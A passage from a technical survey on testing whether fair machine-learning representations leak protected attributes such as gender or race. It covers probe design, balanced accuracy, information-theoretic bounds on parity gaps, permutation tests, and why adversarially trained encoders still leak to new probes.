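For example, selection rates of 40 percent and 50 percent give a balanced error of 0.45. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general form ½ − (β/2)(1/τ − 1) for a legal threshold τ other than 0.8.

Balanced error is a poor check on the 80 percent rule when an employer selects few people. If it selects 1 percent of the minority and 2 percent of the majority, the ratio is 0.5, which breaches the rule, but the balanced error is 0.495. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound becomes uninformative as β approaches zero. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) notes that the balanced error can be arbitrarily close to one half whatever the ratio between two selection rates. If the best possible balanced accuracy is near 0.5, the difference between selection rates must therefore be small, but their ratio can still be far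 from 1.

*Provably Fair Representations* extends the argument from a single selection rule to every rule that uses Z. It proves that no parity gap can exceed 1 − 2 × (minimum balanced error), which is the same limit as TV. It also derives a limit on the ratio of approval rates, based on the highest probability of group membership at any value of Z. In the 10 percent example, that probability is 0.47, which gives a limit of 1 to 8. The bank reaches this limit when it approves everyone with Z = 1.

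### Why a probe gives a floor and not a ceiling

The formula for the largest gap uses the best possible balanced accuracy, but a tester has only the balanced accuracy of a particular probe. If that accuracy is b, a bank could approve everyone the probe labels "minority" and produce a gap of 2b − 1. The largest gap is therefore at least 2b − 1, apart from sampling error in the test. It may be much larger, because a better classifier might separate the groups more accurately. In the 10 percent example, a probe that ignored Z would have a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and give a lower bound of zero, although the bank could still produce a gap of 0.70.

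AUROC also gives a lower bound on the worst gap. AUROC − 0.5 is an average, across cut-offs, of the difference between the two groups' shares scoring above the cut-off. Each difference is at most TV, so the worst gap is at least AUROC − 0.5. In the example, this bound is 0.35, which is correct but weaker than the 0.70 from balanced accuracy.

Feldman and colleagues' procedure for certifying a dataset depends on the ceiling. They train a support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups by as wide a margin as possible, and weight the training examples so that both groups count equally. If the classifier's balanced error is high enough, they declare the data free from disparate impact. Their proof assumes that the classifier is optimal.

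They tested the procedure on Adult, the German credit data and promotion exam results for 118 firefighters, altering each dataset to varying degrees to hide the protected attribute. Among the versions that passed, a few led to selection ratios slightly below 0.8, but none led to ratios far below it. One result on Adult shows why the assumption of an optimal classifier matters. With naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the columns as independent within each group, the balanced error for predicting sex had already reached 0.5, but further alterations kept making the income predictions fairer. If 0.5 had been the best possible error, men and women would have had identical distributions, and every rule would already have selected them at equal rates. Naive Bayes was probably missing differences that remained in the data.

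It also matters who chooses the probe. *Provably Fair Representations* warns that a party interested mainly in predicting Y accurately may have an incentive to use a weak learner, because this makes the representation look fair. In their workshop report *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) describe a similar problem for regulators, which is that people who receive the data may have more powerful models than those used to hide the attribute.

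Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, use balanced accuracy as their main measure of concealment. They consider encoders whose makers don't know what later users will predict. They call a representation α-fair if the total variation distance between the groups' distributions is at most α, and prove that this holds exactly when no classifier can predict the group with balanced accuracy above ½ + α/2. Their probe is a seven-layer network with skip connections, each layer eight times as wide as the input. They found it considerably stronger than earlier probes, and making it deeper or wider helped only marginally.

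They used this probe to predict sex on the Adult dataset, and a network of the same design to predict income. They adapted the earlier methods to train without income labels. The third column of the table shows 2b − 1, where b is the probe's score.

| Representation | Balanced accuracy for sex | 2b − 1 | Parity gap of the income predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with no fairness penalty | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.177 |
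| Beutel and colleagues | 0.827 | 0.654 | 0.187 |
| Louizos and colleagues | 0.745 | 0.490 | 0.145 |
| Zemel and colleagues | 0.667 | 0.334 | 0.097 |
| FFVAE, a later variational autoencoder | 0.628 | 0.256 | 0.044 |
| Shen and colleagues, better of two settings | 0.573 | 0.146 | 0.029 |

Plain accuracy could have hidden most of these differences. With Adult's two-to-one split between men and women, balanced accuracy can reach 0.75 even when no classifier beats the majority-class baseline on plain accuracy. The last four rows are all below 0.75.

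Each figure in the third column is a lower bound on the worst gap that a bank could produce, because it comes from one network's score. Shen and colleagues present these figures as fairness guarantees and report that all of them held. The income predictions stayed below them because the network that made them was trained to predict income, not to separate men from women. For their own encoder, the probe shows that some decision rule has a gap of about 0.15, but not that every rule stays below 0.15, although their check with larger networks makes a much wider gap less likely.

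### The mutual-information version

A limit on mutual information also limits the parity gap. Researchers had often justified reducing this information by pointing out that no later processing of Z can add information about S. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* objects that this fact alone implies nothing about parity, and proves a direct relationship instead. Write I(Z; S) for the mutual information, Δ for the parity gap of any rule that uses Z, and π for the share of one of two groups. Then

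I(Z; S) ≥ (1 − π) f(πΔ) + π f((1 − π)Δ)

f(V) = max{ ln[(2 + V)/(2 − V)] − 2V/(2 + V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }

Information is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The right side of the first line rises with Δ, so a representation that carries little information can't allow a large gap.

The proof has three steps. Mutual information is the average divergence between each group's distribution and the distribution for the whole population. Each divergence is at least f(V), where V is the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. The parity gap is at most the value of V for the two groups' distributions. This last step is loose by a factor of two, because the gap is at most the total variation distance, which is half of V. Replacing Δ with 2Δ on the right side of the inequality therefore gives a valid, tighter bound.

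The factor makes a large difference in the 10 percent example, where Z carries 0.113 nats. The published inequality allows any Δ up to 1.50, which rules out nothing because a gap can't exceed 1. The tighter version limits Δ to 0.75, close to the true maximum of 0.70.

*Provably Fair Representations* gives an earlier bound of this kind, based on the uncertainty about S that remains after seeing Z. The bound is loose when the groups are uneven in size. For a minority of 10 percent, it allows a gap of 0.89 even when Z reveals nothing about S and the true gap is zero.

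A mutual-information bound limits the parity gap only if the tester knows how much information Z carries about the protected attribute, or has an upper limit on it. A probe provides neither, because a classifier's cross-entropy gives only a lower limit on that information, as *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* points out. In the 10 percent example, a probe that ignored Z would have a cross-entropy gain of zero, and a tester who used zero as the mutual information would wrongly conclude that no parity gap was possible.

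## Training the probe and judging its score

A weak probe understates leakage, so the tester has to train the probe about as well as a capable attacker would. The tester then has to check whether the probe's score differs from the majority-class baseline by more than chance would explain.

### From records to a score

The first lender has 10,000 past applicants, 30 percent of them from the minority. The tester might use 5,000 to train the encoder, 3,000 to train the probe, 1,000 to choose the probe's settings (validation) and 1,000 for the final test.

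All of a person's records should go into the same set, either training or test. If someone applied for a loan twice and the applications are split between the two sets, the probe can get the test application right by matching it to the training application and repeating that label. This doesn't help an attacker, who already has that person's label.

The training and test sets should also contain the same proportion of each group. When a tester randomly splits a dataset with two groups of equal size, a group that makes up slightly more than half of the training set tends to make up slightly less than half of the test set. A probe that learns only which group is more common will then score slightly below 0.5.

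The probe should use data from people who were not in the encoder's training set. Training adjusts the encoder until S is hard to predict from Z for the people in that set, but Z may hide S less well for anyone else. The bank will mostly make decisions about new applicants, so their representations matter most. If the bank will also receive representations of people in the encoder's training set, those should be tested separately.

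The tester then freezes the encoder and exports Z in exactly the form that recipients will get. With a variational encoder, for example, a random draw of Z is noisier than the mean of its distribution, so a tester who probes the draws may underestimate leakage if the bank receives the means.

Vector length can matter too. During training, Simai and colleagues scale each vector to length 1 before measuring its dependence on S, which prevents the encoder from lowering the measured dependence just by shrinking its vectors. But the penalty then doesn't measure any difference in length between the groups. Only a probe that receives the vectors at their original lengths could detect that difference.

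The usual probe is an MLP trained to minimise cross-entropy. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the probabilities that minimise cross-entropy are the true values of P(S | Z). The tester can then get the best rule for plain or balanced accuracy by choosing the right cut-off. Accuracy is a poor training target because a tiny change in the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to adjust them.

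The validation set is for choosing the probe's learning rate, network size and when to stop training. A probe that trains for too long starts to fit chance patterns in the training set and gets worse on other data. Cross-entropy is also a better guide than accuracy for these choices. When the groups are unequal in size, validation accuracy may stay at the majority-class baseline for every setting, even if some settings let the probe detect the protected attribute and others don't.

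An MLP starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can end with different scores. The tester trains several probes and keeps the one that does best on the validation set, as an attacker would. If the claim is about one particular encoder, such as one a credit bureau will release, the tester needs to test only that encoder. To support a claim about a method, the tester needs to train several encoders from different random seeds, because some may leak more than others.

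Finally, the tester runs the chosen probe on the test set only once. Choosing among probes by their test scores would bias the result upwards. Suppose the groups are equal in size, Z reveals nothing about group membership, and several probes make independent guesses about 1,000 test people. On average, the best of three probes would score 0.513 and the best of 20 would score 0.530.

### Two controls

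A score near the baseline may mean that Z hides S or that the probe is poor. Running the same probe on the raw input X helps to tell which. If the probe recovers S from X but not from Z, the training procedure and the amount of data were good enough to find S in at least one form. In Simai and colleagues' experiments, the gender probe was at least 99.4 percent accurate on the original embeddings of people's biographies, so a score in the fifties on the edited embeddings reflects a real change in the embeddings.

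The encoder may still have left traces of S in a form that is harder to learn. Simai and colleagues measured this kind of effect for a different attribute, whether a prompt to a language model was toxic. Probes of the model's internal vectors detected toxicity with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent by chance. After an edit called MiMiC, which matches the means and covariances of the two classes, new probes scored 71.3 percent.

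But MiMiC is reversible, and when Simai and colleagues undid it, new probes scored 84.9 percent. A reversible edit removes no information, so the best possible accuracy is the same with or without it. The probes that scored 71.3 percent were therefore at least 13.6 points below that.

For the second control, the tester randomly shuffles the sensitive labels among the people in each set and trains the probe again. Shuffling preserves the group shares but breaks any link between Z and S, so the new score measures what chance and overfitting produce. A probe that learns only the group shares will score exactly the baseline. One that overfits will assign some people to the minority based on noise, which lowers its expected accuracy. If it assigns 30 percent of the lender's applicants to the minority this way, its expected score is 0.58, the same as proportional guessing.

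High accuracy on the shuffled training labels shows only that the network can memorise. But if scores on shuffled test labels are repeatedly above the baseline, the procedure probably contains a mistake, such as choosing the probe by its test score.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Researchers also use probes to study what language models represent, and in that work they worry that a probe can be too powerful. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that a representation encodes grammar or only that the probe learned grammar from its training labels.

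Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech, using vectors from an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could do well only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They call the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task its selectivity.

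| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech (%) | Accuracy on control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP is barely better than the linear probe at the real task, but much better at memorising. Hewitt and Liang conclude that its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, and they recommend more selective probes.

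Later work questioned what control tasks measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the language model had random weights, so the result depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a single fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language. It also works out the score of a probe that only memorises. If u is the share of test words that never appeared in training, and m is the share of the most common label, the score is

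1 − u(1 − m)

This formula also shows why Hewitt and Liang's worry matters less when the question is whether anyone can recover S at all. If we apply the formula to people instead of words and split the data by person, nobody in the test set appears in the training set. Then u is 1, and the memorising probe scores m, the majority-class baseline.

A probe that reliably beats the baseline must have found a pattern in Z that holds for new people. An attacker can exploit that pattern even if it takes a large network to find, so a tester of fair representations shouldn't restrict the probe to make it more selective, because a restricted probe may miss leakage.

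A version of the control task is still useful for checking the split. The tester assigns each person a random label and applies it to all of that person's records. If a probe predicts these labels better than the baseline, some people are probably in both the training set and the test set.

### Is the gap larger than chance?

Suppose the majority-class baseline is 0.66 and a probe scores 0.68. If the probe's true accuracy were 0.66, its score on n test people would vary with a standard error of

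√(0.66 × 0.34 / n)

For 1,000 people the standard error is 0.015, so the score is 1.3 standard errors above the baseline. A gap at least this large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. For 20,000 people the standard error is 0.0034, so the same score is 6 standard errors above the baseline, which would almost never happen by chance.

On 1,000 people, the probe's accuracy is not significantly above the 0.66 baseline at the 5 percent level. Its true accuracy could still be as much as four percentage points above the baseline, because the 95 percent upper limit is about 0.70.

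To show that the excess is small, the tester has to choose a margin in advance and check that the upper limit falls within it. The table uses a margin of 0.02, so the upper limit must be below 0.68.

| Test people | Score | Upper limit on true accuracy | Detectable excess over 0.66? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.685 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.704 | No | No |
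| 20,000 | 0.66 | 0.666 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.67 | 0.675 | Yes | Yes |
| 20,000 | 0.68 | 0.685 | Yes | No |

With 1,000 people, even a score exactly at the baseline is not enough to show that the probe's accuracy is less than 0.02 above the baseline. The tester would need about 1,500 people to show that, and about 6,100 for a margin of 0.01. With 20,000 people, a score of 0.67 is evidence that the probe beats the baseline, but by less than 0.02. These limits apply only to this particular probe, and a better one might exceed them.

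When the groups differ in size, it makes more sense to set the margin on balanced accuracy. Its sampling error depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. If the probe is right about half the time in each group, the standard error is 0.016 with 500 test people from each group, but 0.026 with 100 from one and 900 from the other.

Some testers average scores over several splits of the same data. The training sets overlap, so the scores are not independent, and the usual formula makes the average look more precise than it is. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022) compares the fairness of pairs of models over 15 test folds using a correction by Nadeau and Bengio. The correction multiplies the variance of the scores by 1/J + n_test/n_train instead of 1/J, where J is the number of splits. With 15 splits that each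 hold back a fifth of the data, the corrected standard error is 2.2 times as large as the uncorrected one.

### Permutation tests

Comparing a score with the baseline shows whether the probe beats a constant guess. A permutation test asks directly whether the probe's predictions are related to S:

1. Keep the probe's predictions for the test people fixed.
2. Shuffle the test people's sensitive labels and recalculate the accuracy.
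3. Repeat this several hundred times.
4. Count how often the shuffled accuracy is at least as high as the real one.

If this rarely happens, the predictions are related to S, so Z must leak.

Two probes can both score 0.68 on the same 1,000 test people, 660 of whom belong to the majority, even if Probe A labels only 40 people "minority" and Probe B labels 400.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
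| People labelled "minority" | 40 | 400 |
| Number of those labels that are correct | 30 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Average accuracy after shuffling | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| Standard deviation after shuffling | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Standard deviations between real and shuffled accuracy | 5.6 | 10 |

Both scores are only 1.3 standard errors above the baseline, yet the permutation test leaves almost no doubt that Z leaks information about S. This is because Probe B predicts the minority label so often that it would be expected to score only 0.532 if its predictions were unrelated to S. Reaching even 0.66 required a lot of information about S.

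This version of the test is valid for a single probe chosen in advance. If the tester chose the best of several probes by their test scores, they must also score every probe on each set of shuffled labels and keep the highest score. Otherwise the comparison is biased in favor of the real score. A tester can also retrain the probes for every shuffle, which amounts to running the shuffled-label control many times. This checks the whole procedure but takes far more computing time.

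### A recent protocol in practice

In October 2026, Simai and colleagues tested their edited embeddings with most of these tools. They based their protocol on that of Akbari and colleagues, who try several nonlinear probes and report the highest accuracy. Akbari and colleagues also put the majority-class share at the origin of every plot, which makes the remaining leakage easy to see. When they edited embeddings from a language model fine-tuned for the task, the best competing method still left probe accuracy 12 to 14 points above the baseline on each of three datasets.

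Simai and colleagues use an MLP with five hidden layers of 128 units as their probe. They train it three times from different random weights and keep the highest accuracy. They note that much earlier work used a single hidden layer of 100 units, which could make an edit look more effective than it is. They also train the encoder from five random seeds and report the seed with the best balance of task accuracy and low leakage.

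Keeping the strongest probe makes the test harder to pass, but keeping the best encoder makes the method look better than it would in a typical run. Choosing the encoder on the same test set used for the reported results would also make its leakage score somewhat too low.

On the biographies, their edit preserved about 74 percent accuracy in predicting profession at a gender accuracy of about 56 percent, which they call "approximately chance". Two versions of Akbari and colleagues' method preserved 56 and 61 percent accuracy in predicting profession. The gender accuracy is 2.3 points above the majority-class baseline of 53.7 percent, the share of men. That difference is two standard errors if the test set has about 1,900 people, and more if it is larger.

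They then tried three other kinds of probe: a four-layer MLP, a support vector machine that can learn curved boundaries, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each person the most common label among the most similar people in the training data. Besides the biographies, they used two collections of tweets, DIAL-MENTION and DIAL-SENTIMENT, in which the protected attribute is race, inferred from dialect.

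| Dataset | Baseline (%) | Four-layer MLP (%) | Support vector machine (%) | Nearest neighbours (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 53.7 | 55.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 |
| DIAL-MENTION | 50.1 | 52.9 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | 63.1 | 64.1 | 63.8 | 62.4 |

Simai and colleagues conclude that their main findings don't depend on the type of probe. That is reasonable for DIAL-SENTIMENT, where every score is within about a point of the baseline, but less so for DIAL-MENTION, where the nearest-neighbour probe is 7.2 points above it. That difference would be more than four standard errors even with only 1,000 test tweets. The two groups are almost equal in size, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same. A recipient could use this probe to produce a parity gap of about 0.15.

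They also ran permutation tests on the tweets, using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of a probe's accuracy. HSIC measures dependence by adding up the squared covariances between many functions of Z and functions of S. For each sample size, they tested 20 separate samples of tweets, shuffled the labels 500 times for each, and accepted a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Representation | Dependence detected, 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
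|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings, both datasets | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Edited, DIAL-MENTION | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Edited, DIAL-SENTIMENT | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the edited embeddings fully concealed the protected attribute, about one test in 20 would still detect a leak by chance. Detecting one in 10 or 13 of 20 tests is therefore strong evidence that the embeddings still leak. On DIAL-SENTIMENT, the permutation test found a leak that the probes had barely detected, if at all.

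The edit removed most of the measured dependence, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and at least 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. But these factors may overstate the removal, because Simai and colleagues trained their encoder to reduce an estimate of HSIC. An encoder may do better on the measure it was trained to reduce than on others, just as it may hide the attribute from the adversary it was trained against but not from a new probe.

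### Scores below the baseline

The nearest-neighbour probe scored 62.4 percent on DIAL-SENTIMENT, just under the baseline of 63.1 percent. Like the German credit scores below 0.725, this score does not indicate better concealment than a score at the baseline would. The shortfall comes from the probe, the data or chance.

A probe may score below the majority-class baseline because it was badly trained. It may have fitted noise, or training may have stopped before it learned even how common each group is. In that case, the probe usually scores below the baseline on the validation set too, and more data or better settings should raise its score.

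Another is a difference in group shares between the training and test sets, as in the example of the lender's branches. Counting the labels in both sets reveals it.

The third common cause is class weighting, which gives mistakes on the smaller group more weight in training. The probe then tends to predict "minority" more often, which can raise balanced accuracy while lowering plain accuracy. This is how a probe could use the second lender's leak and still score 0.89, below the baseline of 0.90. A permutation test would have detected that leak.

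Cerrato and colleagues (2022) count any distance from the baseline, above or below, as a sign of leakage. They train linear models and random forests to predict the protected attribute S, and report the absolute difference between accuracy and the majority-class share. On representations from the variational fair autoencoder, accuracy fell below that share. They argue that with two groups, an attacker could reverse every prediction and do better than random guessing, so they score this encoder as leaking.

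Their argument works when the groups are equal in size, because reversing the predictions turns an accuracy of 0.40 into 0.60. It usually fails when the groups are unequal. If the baseline is 0.70, reversing the predictions of a probe that scored 0.60 gives only 0.40. The original score would have to be below 0.30 for the reversed predictions to beat the baseline. The absolute difference therefore penalises some encoders merely because a probe trained badly on them.

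Cerrato and colleagues also measured AUROC, which they believed was new for this kind of test. The encoders' gains in hiding S were very small by this measure, as one would expect if the encoders had brought accuracy close to the baseline while leaving much of the information about S in place. Cerrato and colleagues recommend considering AUROC in future evaluations. It also avoids most of the confusion about scores below the baseline.

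Other papers treat lower probe accuracy as better, however low it falls. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) ranks encoders this way on Adult and the German credit data, with gender as the protected attribute. On Adult, the paper's own encoder has the lowest score, 0.62, against 0.65 to 0.68 for seven others. The results table does not give the majority-class share, but about two thirds of the people in Adult are men. If the test set has the usual mix, always guessing "man" would beat the probe on the paper's encoder by about five percentage points. A score of 0.62 would then not show that an encoder hides gender better than one that scores 0.67.

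The German results are harder to interpret. Klein and Nabi's encoder scores 0.70, and six of the seven others score between 0.79 and 0.81. The dataset has 690 men among its 1,000 customers, so 0.70 is about the baseline for gender. The other encoders' scores come from earlier papers. If those papers also protected gender, the six encoders leaked a lot of information about it. But the paper on unified adversarial invariance gave 0.80 as the majority-class share for this dataset. If the six scores refer to an attribute with that share, they are at the baseline too, and the ten-point difference doesn't show that Klein and Nabi's encoder hides more.

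A very low score can also be well above its baseline. Klein and Nabi tried to hide the identities of 10,177 celebrities in a collection of photographs. Their ordinary probe identified the right person in 0.7 percent of the photographs, and one with about twice the capacity did so in 0.9 percent. Klein and Nabi put chance at less than 0.1 percent, so the two probes were at least seven and nine times as accurate as guessing.

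Rewarding scores below the baseline can also affect which encoder a researcher chooses. Klein and Nabi selected their settings partly by the ratio of accuracy on Y to accuracy on S. On Adult, an encoder with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.62 has a ratio of 1.37, while one with 0.85 and 0.67 has a ratio of 1.27. The first encoder ranks higher even if its probe just trained badly. Replacing any score below the baseline with the baseline would remove this incentive, and the researcher could then use balanced accuracy or AUROC to choose between encoders that tie.

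## Representations that pass one probe and fail a stronger one

A probe's score can understate leakage by an amount that depends on which family of models the tester chose, how well the tester trained them, and how many people with known sensitive labels were in the training data.

The choice of probe family alone can decide whether a representation passes. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and Z is 0 for every man, −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Logistic regression can only give a probability that rises or falls steadily with Z, so it can't give a high probability of "woman" at both −1 and +1 and a low one at 0. Its lowest cross-entropy comes from giving everyone a probability of 0.5, while a decision tree with two cut-offs classifies everyone correctly.

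### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define the amount of information that a given family of predictors can extract. Let V be the family. Each predictor f in V gives a probability for every group, with or without seeing Z. Usable information is the amount by which seeing Z lowers the best cross-entropy in the family:

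H_V(S) = min over f in V of E[−log f(S)]

H_V(S | Z) = min over f in V of E[−log f(S | Z)]

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V can ignore Z when doing so improves prediction, so usable information is never negative. If Z and S are independent, usable information is zero for every family V. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals the mutual information between Z and S.

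In the example, Z has 0 bits of usable information for logistic regression and 1 bit for decision trees. If an attacker squares Z, the value is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so logistic regression can extract the full bit. Squaring Z can't add mutual information about S, but it makes the existing information usable. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. The encrypted text determines the original, so both carry the same mutual information about the topic, but a text classifier can use it only after decryption. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about representations that encode a label in a highly nonlinear form, which can have high mutual information with the label but little usable information about it.

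If V can output the true group shares, usable information is the largest cross-entropy gain that any predictor in V can achieve. Apart from sampling error in the test, this gives

gain of the trained probe ≤ I_V(Z → S) ≤ I(Z; S)

Better training and more labelled data can narrow the first gap. Only a richer family can narrow the second.

A larger family never has less usable information if it contains the smaller one, but the tester may find it harder to train. Xu and colleagues bound the error from estimating usable information on a sample of n people. If all log-probabilities lie between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the error is at most

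4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ) / n)

where R measures how easily the family fits random labels. With B = 5, 10,000 people and 95 percent confidence, the second term alone is 0.27 nats. Since Z can carry at most 0.69 nats about two equal groups, the bound is too loose to rule out a substantial leak. It also covers only the chosen family.

A probe's final accuracy also doesn't show how much data the probe needed. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) therefore also report description length, which measures the effort a probe needs to reach a given performance. A higher value means the protected attribute is harder to learn. They edited embeddings of biographies to hide gender and compared the results with those of an earlier method, FaRM. Probes reached 54.1 percent accuracy on one version of their embeddings and 58.8 percent on FaRM's, against a baseline of 53.5 percent. But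 description length was higher for FaRM, at 237 kilobits compared with 194. FaRM's embeddings therefore look worse by final accuracy but better by description length, and which measure matters more depends on how many labels an attacker has.

### Why an encoder can defeat its adversary and still leak

In adversarial training, the encoder only has to fool the current adversary. Suppose the adversary predicts "woman" whenever the first number in Z is positive. The encoder can fool it by reversing that number's sign. Z is as informative as before, but the adversary is wrong until it learns the new sign, and then the encoder can reverse the sign again. If training stops during this cycle, the adversary's accuracy may be near 50 percent. A new classifier trained on the frozen Z can learn the current sign because it no longer changes.

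A second weakness is that the protection depends on the adversary's model family. Xu and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, adversarial methods minimise the information about the protected attribute that models in that family can use. They trained encoders against several families of neural networks on Adult, the German credit data and Heritage Health, then attacked each encoder with every family. The encoders usually leaked least to the family they had been trained against.

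Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, found that the adversary's score could be misleading even when the new attacker had the same architecture. They trained recurrent networks to encode tweets and predict either whether a tweet was positive or negative or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's gender, age and race, with race inferred mainly from dialect and location. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, with equal numbers from each group, so the majority-class baseline was 50 percent.

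Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal with an adversary that had one hidden layer of 300 units. On the sentiment task, the adversary's accuracy in predicting race stayed near 50 percent throughout training and was 49.0 percent after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0 percent accuracy. The table compares this kind of attack with attacks on encoders trained without an adversary.

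| Task | Protected attribute | Attack without adversarial training (%) | Attack after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

In all four cases, the adversary itself scored around 50 percent. With 10,000 test tweets, a score of 56.0 percent is 12 standard errors above the baseline. Because the groups are equal in size, a score of 56.0 percent also means that a recipient could produce a demographic parity gap of at least 0.12. For race in the mention task, the gap could be at least 0.26.

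Elazar and Goldberg tested whether overfitting was the explanation, meaning that the encoder had hidden race only in its own training tweets. They trained attackers on 90 percent of the encoder's training data and tested them on the other 10 percent. The attackers scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent, so the adversary had missed information even in the tweets it was trained on. On 166,000 tweets not used to train the encoder, the attack on race in the sentiment task reached 59.7 percent.

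Strengthening the adversary only sometimes reduced leakage. For race and sentiment, adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units left slightly more leakage than the original, and attackers scored 56.2 to 58.1 percent. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's score to 54.8 percent, but with ten the encoder couldn't learn the main task.

The same thing happened when Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*. They wanted its representation to hide the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the study that each sample came from. To make the adversary a strong attacker, they updated it five times at every training step and the encoder twice. The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions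 became less correlated with the true attributes.

A logistic regression trained on the frozen representation still recovered considerable information about the attributes, based on a comparison of its balanced accuracy with scores from shuffled labels. Stronger adversarial training usually reduced the leak, but not always.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that some attributes may be correlated with age. Capacity is unlikely to be the main problem, because the adversary was a neural network with layers of 256 and 128 units, which could closely approximate a logistic regression. The logistic regression probably succeeded because it was trained on a representation that was no longer changing.

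### A large test of eight methods

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato and colleagues tested eight methods for leaks using automated machine learning (AutoML), software that tries different kinds of models, preprocessing steps and settings.

| Method | How it hides S | Output of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| DebiasClassifier | Adversary with gradient reversal | Deterministic |
| DeepDomainConfusion | MMD penalty | Deterministic |
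| NVP | Collects information about S in one number, then sets it to zero | Deterministic |
| LFR | Prototypes, as in Zemel and colleagues' method | Deterministic in the software used |
| VFAE | Variational autoencoder with an MMD penalty | Noisy |
| ICVAE | Variational autoencoder with a mutual-information penalty | Noisy |
| BinaryMI | Random binary units with a mutual-information penalty | Noisy and quantised |
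| DetBinaryMI | BinaryMI without the random draws | Quantised |

A quantised encoder rounds its outputs to a small number of values. DetBinaryMI helps separate the effects of rounding and noise.

The six datasets were Adult, COMPAS, the German credit data, a bank's marketing records, and US census data from Alaska and from Hawaii. Cerrato and colleagues chose those two states because AutoML predicted race from the raw data much better than linear models did, which suggested that race would be hard to hide.

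For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits with two thirds of the data for training. On each split they tried 100 combinations of settings with threefold cross-validation, and kept the one that predicted Y best without a fairness penalty. They then trained the encoder again at 11 values of γ from 0 to 1, minimising

(1 − γ) × task loss + γ × fairness loss

About 225,000 model fits produced 7,920 encoders. AutoML then ran about 110,000 more fits, roughly 14 per encoder, to predict the protected attribute S from the outputs of each network's second-to-last layer.

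If an encoder hid S, accuracy should have approached the majority-class share and AUROC 0.5 as γ increased. This happened for the four noisy or quantised methods at higher values of γ. For the four deterministic methods without quantisation, AutoML still did much better than guessing at many or all values of γ. DebiasClassifier gave the best combination of accurate and fair predictions on COMPAS, but its representations still revealed race.

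The pattern is strong evidence that common deterministic encoders can leak a lot of information about S, but weaker evidence that determinism causes the leaks, because the methods differ in other ways. For example, VFAE and DeepDomainConfusion both use an MMD penalty, but VFAE also gives S to its decoder. The researchers also chose each method's settings at γ = 0, so other settings might have hidden S better.

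### Do one-to-one layers explain the leaks?

Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why deterministic encoders leak. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b and applies an activation function σ to every number:

Zⁱ = σ(A Zⁱ⁻¹ + b)

The theorem states that if σ is one-to-one, as tanh and the sigmoid function are, then I(Zⁱ; S) = I(X; S) at every layer. Their proof has three steps:

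1. Each layer gives different outputs for different inputs, so X can be worked out from Zⁱ, and H(Zⁱ) = H(X).
2. For the same reason, H(Zⁱ, S) = H(X, S). Subtracting H(S) from both sides gives H(Zⁱ | S) = H(X | S).
3. Mutual information is H(Zⁱ) − H(Zⁱ | S), so it equals H(X) − H(X | S).

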